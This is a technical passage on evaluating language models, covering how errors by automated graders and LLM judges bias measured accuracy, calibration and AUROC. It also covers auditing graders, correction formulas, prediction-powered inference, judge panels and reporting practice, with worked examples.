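Which grading errors matter more also depends on how accurate the tested models are. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a grader that rejects 5% of its correct answers lowers its score by 4.5 points, while one that accepts 5% of its incorrect answers raises it by only half a point. For a model that gets 10% right, false acceptances change the score more than false rejections.

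### How to audit a grader

A grader's error rates on one benchmark are a poor guide to its error rates on another. In the comparison by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was the fifth-best of the 21 judges on one benchmark and the twentieth on another. Evaluators therefore need to check the grader on their own answers:

1. Run the grader on all the answers and separate those it accepts from those it rejects.
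2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Mix the samples and have people label them without seeing the grader's verdict. They should look up the facts where they can, instead of only comparing answers with the reference.
4. Weight each human label by the number of answers it stands for.
5. Estimate sensitivity and specificity, with an interval for each.

Suppose a grader accepts 700 of 1,000 answers and rejects 300, and people check 100 from each group:

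| Grader's verdict | Correct in sample | Incorrect in sample | Each stands for | Estimated correct | Estimated incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 98 | 2 | 7 answers | 686 | 14 |
| Rejected | 25 | 75 | 3 answers | 75 | 225 |

Sensitivity is 686/761, or 90%, and specificity is 225/239, or 94%. Without the weights, they would be 80% and 97%. The audit also shows that about 76% of the answers are correct, although the grader accepted only 70%.

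Approximate 95% intervals run from 87% to 93% for sensitivity and from 82% to 98% for specificity. The specificity interval is much wider because it depends on just two false acceptances. If people had found one, the specificity estimate would have been 97%, and if they had found four, 89%.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when doctors biopsy mainly patients with abnormal scans. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50, but biopsy only 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After weighting each group's biopsy results to represent the whole group, the sensitivity is 57% and the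 specificity is 91%, so the scan's main weakness is that it misses cancers.

But weighting can't make up for observing too few errors. In the same example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. An audit that finds only one or two false acceptances needs more checked answers before anyone relies on its estimate of specificity.

The weights also have to reflect how the sample was chosen. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, tested a correction that resamples the checked cases according to their chance of selection. Such methods assume that this chance depends only on what the analyst has recorded, which is not true when an auditor picks out answers that look odd.

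### Checking only rejections or disagreements

Many benchmark audits cover only the answers that the grader rejected. In the example above, such an audit would show that about 75 answers, a quarter of the rejections, were wrongly rejected. If all 700 accepted answers were correct, the true accuracy would be 77.5% and the sensitivity 90.3%. These are upper limits, apart from sampling error, because any false acceptance would lower both. The audit can't be used to estimate specificity.

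Checking only accepted answers makes a grader's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns of the same bias when only positive test results are confirmed. An audit with no rejected answers can't contain a false rejection, so the grader appears to have perfect sensitivity.

Another shortcut is to run two graders and check only the answers where they disagree. This can show which grader is more accurate, because when they give the same label, they are either both right or both wrong. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 answers, and people side with the first grader on 70. The first grader then has 40 more correct labels, which makes it 4 percentage points more accurate. The comparison of two judges on Omni-MATH supports this kind of conclusion about which judge is more accurate.

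Checking only the disagreements can't show how accurate either grader is. If both graders are wrong on 50 of the 900 answers they agree on, the first grader's accuracy is 92%, but an auditor who trusts the shared labels would calculate 97%. The medical review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says this approach is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. A better design is to check every disagreement and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results, as the EVOUNA comparison did.

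All of this assumes the human labels are correct. For cases where they are unreliable too, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a project on laboratory evidence, prefers the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" to "sensitivity" and "specificity".

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Even a useless grader can agree with people most of the time. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with people 90% of the time.

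*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this with the same formula as Scott's pi:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pi assumes both graders accept the same share of answers, while kappa uses each one's own share. If people accept 90% of answers and the grader accepts 100%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

Norman and colleagues calculated both measures for about 541,000 judgements. Most of their data are preferences or judgements of quality between two responses, so the figures don't carry over directly to correctness labels. These are three of their judges on RewardBench, where the judge has to pick the better response of each pair:

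| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 0.898 |
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 0.745 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 82.9% | 0.616 |

On average, kappa was about 10 points lower than raw agreement on RewardBench and nearly 39 points lower on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences. The MT-Bench gap is misleading because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. Chance agreement alone can't explain the gap. If chance agreement is one third, as the paper assumes, Gemini's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77, but the reported value is 0.51.

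The study also shows that a judge can give repeatable results without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent between runs on MT-Bench but had the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness.

Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how common correct answers are. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity agrees with people 90% of the time however many answers are correct, but its kappa is 0.80 when half the answers are correct and only 0.43 when 95% are. A low kappa for a strong model's answers therefore doesn't prove that the grader is poor.

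Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend two measures that don't have this problem. *Youden's J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1, and balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so both always rank graders in the same order. In one of their cases, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contained one. The judge with the higher raw accuracy, 90% against 85%, missed 43% of the violations, while the other missed 24%. The judge that missed fewer violations had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%.

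It is still best to report sensitivity and specificity themselves, because correcting a score requires both.

### The correction formula

A benchmark's reported score is the share of answers the grader accepts. Some of these are correct, and some are incorrect answers that it accepts by mistake:

observed accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.80 and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.99. The grader accepts 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.688 of the answers correctly and 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 by mistake, so the observed accuracy is 0.69.

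Multiplying out the right-hand side gives:

observed accuracy = true accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving this for true accuracy gives the correction:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.69 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.68/0.85, or 0.80 again. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

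The denominator is Youden's J. Collot and colleagues point out that the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J, provided the grader's error rates are the same for both. With a J of 0.85, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points.

If the audit covers the same answers as the score, the weighted audit already gives the corrected accuracy, and the formula adds nothing new. The formula is more useful for applying the audit's error rates to new answers. It corrects the overall score but can't identify which labels are wrong.

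### Intervals and the number of human labels

A corrected score is less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. Let p be the observed accuracy on n answers and θ the corrected accuracy. Let the human-labelled answers include m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones:

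variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side, with small adjustments for small samples.

Here is the example again, with 1,000 graded answers and another 200 that people have labelled. The calculations leave out the small-sample adjustments and assume that every estimate lands on its expected value:

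| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's labels, uncorrected | 69% | ±2.9 points |
| Correction formula, 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers | 80% | ±7.2 points |
| Correction formula, 179 correct and 21 incorrect answers | 80% | ±5.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference (described below) | 80% | ±4.1 points |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true accuracy.

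The third row uses a rule from Lee and colleagues for dividing human labels between correct and incorrect answers:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

Here, most answers are correct and the grader's main fault is rejecting them, so more labels should go to estimating sensitivity. Since nobody knows the two error rates in advance, the procedure starts with a small pilot, for example ten answers of each kind. If the true false-acceptance rate is 1%, a sample of 21 incorrect answers will usually contain no false acceptances. The sample of correct answers has to be drawn from both accepted and rejected answers. If it comes only from accepted ones, the grader's sensitivity will look perfect, and weighting can't correct the estimate.

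In this example, the correction formula does worse than averaging the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula does better. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and there is no limit on the number of graded answers, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the formula does better when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, when it is between 6% and 94%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two responses, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot responses. Judges often do better when they have a reference answer, so the formula may be useful more often on factual benchmarks.

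*Prediction-powered inference* is usually a better use of the same labels. It starts with the human labels and uses the grader to adjust for the luck of the draw. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is:

human-labelled accuracy + λ × (grader's score on the other answers − grader's score on the human-labelled answers)

The number λ depends on how informative the grader is and is about 0.53 in the example. Suppose people accept 78% of the 200 answers, and the grader accepts 67% of them and 69% of the other 1,000. The 200 answers were probably slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate rises to 78 + 0.53 × (69 − 67), or about 79%. With an uninformative grader, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is just the human-labelled accuracy.

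Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples. However, prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. Lee and colleagues showed that it becomes biased if the two sets differ in their share of correct answers, whereas the correction formula stays valid as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when new human labels come from the answers under test, and the correction formula is for error rates measured elsewhere.

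### When the correction fails

The correction formula fails if a grader's error rates change from one model to another. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based mathematics graders rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models. Suppose a strong model has a true accuracy of 90%, and the grader accepts 92% of its correct answers and none of its incorrect ones. Its observed accuracy is then 82.8%. If the evaluator corrects this using a sensitivity of 98%, measured on a weaker model, the score rises only to 84.5%.

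With a poor judge, the correction can make a comparison much worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects. The table shows Gemma's lead in points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
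| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the formula with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind when it was actually ahead, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. The formula divides by J, and dividing by a number so close to zero magnifies every error, so using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the difference.

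These judges were much worse than the better graders in the opening table. The LLM judge in the EVOUNA comparison had a J of about 0.78, so the same mismatch would cause less error there. Still, the mathematics result shows that using shared error rates for the models can mislead even when J doesn't clearly differ between them. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and weakening the conclusion if J is low or differs a lot between models.

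Error rates can also vary within one model's answers, for example between short and long responses. An evaluator can correct each group separately and combine the results, but each group then needs enough human labels of its own. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to vary within a model's answers.

### Grading in two stages

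Improving the labels is better than correcting the score afterwards. One way to improve them is to send the answers that a rule-based grader rejects to an LLM judge.

Suppose the rule accepts 86% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones. The judge then accepts 80% of the correct answers that are left and 5% of the incorrect ones:

sensitivity = 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.80 = 0.972

false acceptance = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

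The two-stage grader misses only 2.8% of correct answers instead of 14%, but it accepts about 6% of incorrect ones instead of 1%. Whether the score gets more accurate depends on the model:

| True accuracy | Score from the rule alone | Score from the rule and judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 51.6% |
| 80% | 69.0% | 79.0% |

With these rates, the second stage helps when a model's true accuracy is above about 29%. For weaker models, the extra false acceptances outweigh the correct answers it recovers.

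The judge's rates have to come from answers that the rule has rejected, because these are harder to grade than the rest.

When the first grader's errors are mainly wrong answers it accepts, as with code tests, the second check should go to the accepted answers. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for panels of judges that have no reference answers, checking accepted answers against evidence when there is a high risk that the judges share an error.

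### Do several judges help?

If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). In practice, judges often make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. On the main test, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is:

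effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel was 0.2 points more accurate than its best member on this test, but 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. Weighting the votes by accuracy helped little. These tests include many items on which people disagree, so grading short answers against a reference could give different results. Kohli also used human labels to identify the best judge. Without such labels, a panel at least offers some protection against choosing a bad judge.

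*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar overlap among judges, with ten providing about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Counting every vote as separate evidence made a difference look statistically significant in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair of responses counted once.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges rechecked cases in which another judging model, Jev, had been confidently wrong. Their median verdict matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases.

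Panels of judges sometimes help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than every individual judge. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family was more useful than adding a new prompt. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a plain average of several judges scored 0.58 on one task, while the best individual judge scored 0.63. A weighted average scored 0.65, and choosing the judges separately for each item did better still.

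For short factual answers, one strong LLM judge and a human audit are probably a better use of resources than a large panel of judges. A second judge from another model family is still useful for finding answers the two judges disagree on, which people should check.

### What to report

A small detail of the grading software can obscure what caused a result. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But their program counted any first verdict it couldn't parse as a vote for response A, and it didn't save the judges' full replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

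For others to reproduce a set of labels, a report needs to include:

- the version of the benchmark and its reference answers, with any items left out
- the prompts given to the model and its full responses
- the rules for extraction and normalisation, and the version and settings of any grading software
- for an LLM judge, the exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature, the number of runs and the way the program reads verdicts
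- for code, the tests, the software environment, and the limits on time and memory
- the number of responses without an answer or verdict, and how the score counts them
- the label for every response

The report should also describe the audit so that readers can judge how far to trust the labels. It should explain how the evaluators chose the answers, how many they checked from each group and what the human annotators could see, and give the sensitivity and specificity for each model with intervals. If the evaluators correct the score, the report should give the formula and the source of its error rates. Fiedler adds that a report should specify which kinds of uncertainty its intervals cover, such as the choice of questions, the size of the human-labelled sample or variation between runs of the judge.

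Even a complete description may not be enough to recreate an LLM judge's labels. Norman and colleagues note that companies sometimes change the models behind their online services without announcing it. Saved responses and labels let other researchers check the original grading after the judge has changed or disappeared.

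## How label errors distort measurements of confidence

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.90 each and 900 of them are correct, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.99 accepts 774 of the correct answers and 1 of the incorrect ones, so the measured accuracy is 77.5%. An evaluator who trusts these labels will conclude that the model is overconfident by 12.5 percentage points.

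### A calibrator that learns the grader's mistakes

The previous section's formula for observed accuracy also applies at each level of confidence, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives for any yes-or-no label with fixed error rates. If a share c of the answers at some level are correct, the grader above accepts a share of 0.85c + 0.01:

| Confidence (equal to the true share correct) | Share the grader accepts |
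|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 0.435 |
| 0.70 | 0.605 |
| 0.90 | 0.775 |
| 1.00 | 0.860 |

The gap is widest at high confidence, so a strong model that is usually right and knows it will look the most overconfident.

An evaluator who now fits a calibrator to these labels will get one that turns 0.90 into 0.775. Here is how the confidence scores before and after, first with the grader's labels and then with the true ones:

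| Confidence | ECE, grader's labels | Brier score, grader's labels | ECE, true labels | Brier score, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw (0.90) | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Calibrated (0.775) | 0 | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.106 |

If the same grader labelled the test split, both measures show an improvement even though the calibrator has made a well-calibrated model underconfident. A separate test split protects against overfitting to one sample, but it can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes in both splits.

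A lenient grader hides overconfidence. For example, a model's confidence in its programs might be 0.70 when only 60% of them are correct. If the tests also pass a quarter of the wrong programs, 70% of all the programs pass and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

A grader's error rates often vary with the model's confidence. Rule-based mathematics graders, for example, reject a larger share of correct answers to hard questions, on which a model is probably less confident. If the error rates were the same at every level of confidence, an evaluator could remove the distortion by applying the correction formula to each bin. Chen and colleagues leave error rates that vary with difficulty as an open problem for their correction methods.

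### How one wrong label affects a comparison

A *confidence rule* is a way of assigning confidence to answers, such as taking the model's stated confidence or passing it through a calibrator. Evaluators often try several rules and keep the one with the lowest Brier score. Feng and colleagues worked out exactly how a wrong label affects that choice.

Suppose rules a and b give an answer the confidences p and q. If the label is y, the difference between their squared errors is

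(p − y)² − (q − y)² = p² − q² − 2y(p − q)

The label appears only in the last term. If the true label is Y but the grader gives s, the difference therefore changes by

shift = −2 × (p − q) × (s − Y)

The average of these shifts over all answers is the error in the Brier comparison. A negative shift favours rule a, because lower Brier scores are better.

In one of the study's examples, exact match rejected a correct answer, so s − Y is −1. The model's stated confidence was 1.00, and isotonic regression had lowered it to 0.72. With the true label, the squared error is 0 for the stated confidence and 0.08 for the isotonic rule. With the wrong label, the errors are 1 and 0.52, so the isotonic rule looks much better although it is actually worse on this answer. The wrong label changes the isotonic rule's squared error relative to that of the stated confidence by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1), or −0.56.

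A wrong label has no effect on the comparison if both rules give the answer the same confidence. Otherwise, a false rejection always favours the rule with the lower confidence, and a false acceptance favours the one with the higher. Almost all exact-match errors are false rejections, so they consistently favour whichever rule is less confident in the correct answers that exact match rejects.

The effect of label errors depends on which answers are mislabeled as well as how many. In one group of 20 trivia answers, an LLM judge with a five-point scale led to the wrong rule on every run. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the judge's errors among answers with the same human label, only 8.2% of shuffles still led to the wrong rule.

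### An experiment with frozen predictions

Feng and colleagues tested the effect on 300 questions, 100 each from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of the small open model Qwen3-8B gave a short answer to each question. In a separate call, each model output a probability that its answer was correct.

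Of the 300 questions, 55 had already been used for development. The researchers used 107 of the others to fit Platt and isotonic calibrators, 48 to choose among rules for assigning confidence, and 90 for the test. Besides the calibrators, the rules included the stated confidence and a constant, which gives every answer the same confidence. For Qwen, they also included a confidence computed from token probabilities. The researchers used exact-match labels for all the fitting and choosing, and they chose a rule separately for each of the six combinations of model and benchmark. They chose a calibrator for four combinations and the constant for two.

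The researchers froze every prediction and choice before anyone labelled the 180 test answers. Two people then labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 115 answers correct and 26 incorrect. Another 37 were refusals, and 2 were impossible to decide.

The table shows the Brier score of the chosen rules minus that of the stated confidence, so a negative number means the chosen rules look better. The second row gives results from a later repeat with new questions.

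| Test | Exact-match labels | Human labels | 95% interval, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 141 answers | −0.239 | +0.103 | 0.033 to 0.166 |
| Repeat, 144 answers | −0.121 | +0.017 | −0.031 to 0.060 |

In the pilot, an apparent gain of 0.239 was really a loss of 0.103. The answers and confidences were the same in both comparisons, so the labels account for the whole difference of 0.342. Exact match's only errors here were 48 false rejections. For these to cause the difference, the chosen rules must have given those answers about 0.50 less confidence, on average, than the model had stated.

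If a system showed users only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would withhold 57.4 more correct answers per 100 under the chosen rules than under the stated confidence, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold 28.4 more correct answers and 2.8 more wrong ones.

The pilot result held up under several checks. Using only one annotator's labels gave a loss of 0.114 or 0.130, depending on the annotator, and counting refusals as failures gave 0.134. But the six groups had only 20 to 27 answers each. Five had results in the same direction as the total, and only one had an interval that excluded zero.

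The repeat used 255 new questions (120 for fitting, 45 for choosing and 90 for the test) and chose one rule for all six groups. Exact match selected the isotonic calibrator. The stated confidence still did better under human labels, but the interval includes zero. Counting the 32 refusals as failures raises the loss to 0.051, and the interval then excludes zero. The pilot is therefore good evidence that exact match can reverse a choice between rules, but not that it usually does.

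Both tests also used models that were mostly right when they answered, so there was little real overconfidence to correct. If a model is too confident, false rejections exaggerate the benefit of lowering its confidence but don't reverse it. Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B rated answers from the EVOUNA comparison of trivia graders. Both calibrators scored better than the raw ratings under human labels, and one of the two scored best under most graders' labels.

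### Random errors and AUROC

AUROC is computed over pairs of one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. If some labels are wrong, some of these pairs really contain two correct or two incorrect answers. Confidence unrelated to the grader's errors ranks the answer labelled correct higher in such pairs only half the time, which pulls the measured AUROC towards 0.5.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the size of the effect. Let u be the share of accepted answers that are correct and v the share of rejected answers that are incorrect. Their result simplifies to

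measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (u + v − 1)

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability p, in which the measured AUROC equals the true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. The two formulas agree when half the answers are correct. If 10% of the labels flip, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82.

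When most answers are correct, false rejections do much more damage, because the few rejected answers then include many correct ones. These are the results for a true AUROC of 0.90 and the grader from the opening example:

| True accuracy | Rejected answers that are correct | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 36% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 73% | 0.61 |

The confidence is equally good in all three rows, and so is the grader. A strong model's confidence can therefore seem much less informative than a weak model's, simply because the strong model makes fewer mistakes.

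On one fixed set of answers, though, random errors shrink every method's AUROC by the same factor. The order of the methods stays the same on average, but the gaps between them shrink and become harder to detect.

### When errors depend on the same thing as confidence

The order can change if the grader's errors are related to confidence. In this invented example, the grader rejects a correct answer because it is long, and method B also gives long answers low confidence:

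| Answer | Correct? | Grader's label | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Short 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Short 3 | Yes | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Long | Yes | 0 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Wrong 1 | No | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong 2 | No | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the true labels, method A has an AUROC of 1 and method B has 0.75. With the grader's labels, A falls to 0.67, while B rises to 1 because it makes the same mistake as the grader.

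Santilli and colleagues found that this happens in practice. One common confidence method uses the probability of the whole response, which tends to be lower for longer responses, as it is for longer multiple-choice options. Many text-overlap graders also give longer responses lower scores. If the reference is "Paris", the response "It is Paris" has a token F1 of 0.50, while "The capital city of France is called Paris" has 0.25. A cut-off of 0.3, which one earlier study used, would accept the first and reject the second.

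They compared eight confidence methods across four models and four question sets, and found that changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. As a check, they also treated response length as a confidence score. Length did about as well as real methods with several overlap and similarity graders, but came last with LLM judges.

Four people labelled each of 450 answers, and LLM judges agreed with them best. The annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so this check can't detect errors in the references. Santilli and colleagues also warn that grading and confidence scores could share biases other than length. Unusual words could lower both a model's confidence and the chance of a match with the reference. Using the same language model as the judge and in the confidence method could create another shared bias.

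### Choosing a convenient grader

If rankings depend on the grader, researchers can make a method look better by choosing a grader that suits it. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much room there is for this. They counted how often each of 14 methods finished in the top three across question-answering tests, first with an average over several LLM judges and then with the most favourable grader for that method:

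| Method | Average of judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (based on the average token log-probability) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

They propose calculating the AUROC separately with each of several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's result reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

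This shows that averaging makes results depend less on the choice of judge, but it doesn't show that averaging makes them more accurate, because judges often make the same mistakes.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend including tasks that a program can check exactly. On one such task, writing text that meets set constraints, most LLM judges produced a very different ranking of the confidence methods than the exact check did. A valid text can mean something completely different from the reference, and only the largest judges, with prompts adapted to the task, could handle this.

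### The best methods lose the most

Few researchers check how their grader affects such results. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation, published from 2020 to March 2026. Of these, 61 used automated judges (including text matching), and only 14 of those (23%) compared the judge with human judgments.

Ilia and Aziz then ran their own test with four small models and 300 questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. A person labelled every answer. They ranked seven confidence methods by AUROC using the human labels, then using labels from many automated judges. They grouped the judges by F1, which combines precision and recall, calling those above 0.7 "good" and those below 0.3 "bad".

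The table shows their results averaged over the 12 combinations of model and question set. The best and worst methods are those that ranked first and last with human labels.

| Source of labels | AUROC of the best method | AUROC of the worst method |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good judges | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Bad judges | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Bad judges reversed the difference between the methods, though good judges preserved most of it. In the worst case, with Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, bad judges raised one method's measured AUROC to about 0.96, from a true value of 0.67.

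Random label errors explain part of the best methods' drop in AUROC. They pull every AUROC towards 0.5 in proportion to its distance from 0.5, so a good method loses more. Each combination also had only 100 questions, so the top method may have ranked first partly by chance. But random errors can't raise an AUROC from 0.67 to 0.96, so the errors behind that increase must be closely related to the confidence scores.

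A judge's F1 only roughly indicates how much its errors distort measurements of confidence. Even judges with F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.9 varied considerably in how well they reproduced the ranking of methods based on human labels. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise testing a judge within the confidence evaluation, by comparing the AUROCs and rankings it produces with those from human labels.

### Pooling benchmarks with different graders

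Evaluators often combine results from several benchmarks, each with its own grader. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at a confidence of 0.90 on both mathematics and trivia. The mathematics grader makes no errors, and the trivia grader is exact match with a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 100%. The model will look perfectly calibrated on mathematics and overconfident by 38 points on trivia. This difference arises entirely because the trivia grader marks correct answers wrong, so it is not evidence that the model is worse calibrated on general knowledge.

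A calibrator fitted to equal numbers of mathematics and trivia answers would lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.71. The model would then seem 19 points underconfident on mathematics and 19 points overconfident on trivia, when it would really be 19 points underconfident on both.

Pooling can also make worthless confidence look informative. Suppose the model is 85% accurate on both benchmarks but always reports a confidence of 0.9 for mathematics and 0.8 for trivia. The true AUROC is 0.5, because the model's confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is correct. With the same two graders and equal numbers of questions, the measured AUROC is 0.70, because mathematics answers have higher confidence and are marked correct more often. If the two confidences were swapped, it would be 0.30.

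Studies still commonly use different graders for different benchmarks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested a training method on 16 benchmarks. Their graders include symbolic equivalence for mathematics, exact match for NQ-Open, containment for PopQA and an LLM judge for TriviaQA. Before training, Qwen3-8B had an average ECE of 34% on the eight mathematics benchmarks and 47% on the other eight. Some of that gap could come from the graders, although the prompt asked for short final answers, which should limit how many correct answers were marked wrong.

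Their main comparison is less affected by label errors because it uses the same graders for models with and without the new training. But if a grader is too strict, training that lowers confidence will still seem more useful than it is.

A comparison of two models on one benchmark can have the same problem if the grader treats their answers differently. If one model answers in full sentences and the other in single words, exact match will make the first look more overconfident.

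The simplest precaution is to measure calibration separately for each benchmark and name the grader next to each result. A combined figure is easier to trust if one grader with known error rates labels all the answers.

### What reduces the damage

Better graders help. Feng and colleagues compared the rule that each grader selected with the one that human labels favoured:

| Answers | Human labels | Exact match | Three LLM judges | FactForm |
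|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (193) | Stated confidence | Isotonic | Stated confidence | Stated confidence |
| Repeat (144) | Stated confidence | Isotonic | Isotonic | Stated confidence |
| EVOUNA (998) | Platt | Constant | Isotonic | Isotonic |

The LLM judges avoided two of exact match's serious mistakes, on the pilot and on EVOUNA. On EVOUNA, the rule picked using the judges' grades was only 0.002 Brier points worse than the best rule, while the rule picked using exact match was 0.042 worse. FactForm, which looks up facts, was right on the first two sets, but its designers had used those answers to develop it. On the only set they had not used, it did no better than the judges.

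Access to facts seems to explain the improvement in the repeat. With exact-match labels, all three calibrated or constant rules wrongly scored better than the stated confidence. Every LLM judge given a card of relevant facts corrected all three comparisons, while judges given only the reference answers corrected none.

Human labels on part of the data are the most direct remedy, because they let an evaluator measure the distortion. Ilia and Aziz found that a relatively small number of labels was enough to tell good judges from bad ones. Measuring calibration takes more labels, because each level of confidence needs its own. With 100 labelled answers at a confidence of 0.90, the 95% interval for the share correct is about ±6 points. That is enough to distinguish 90% from 77.5%, but not from 87%.

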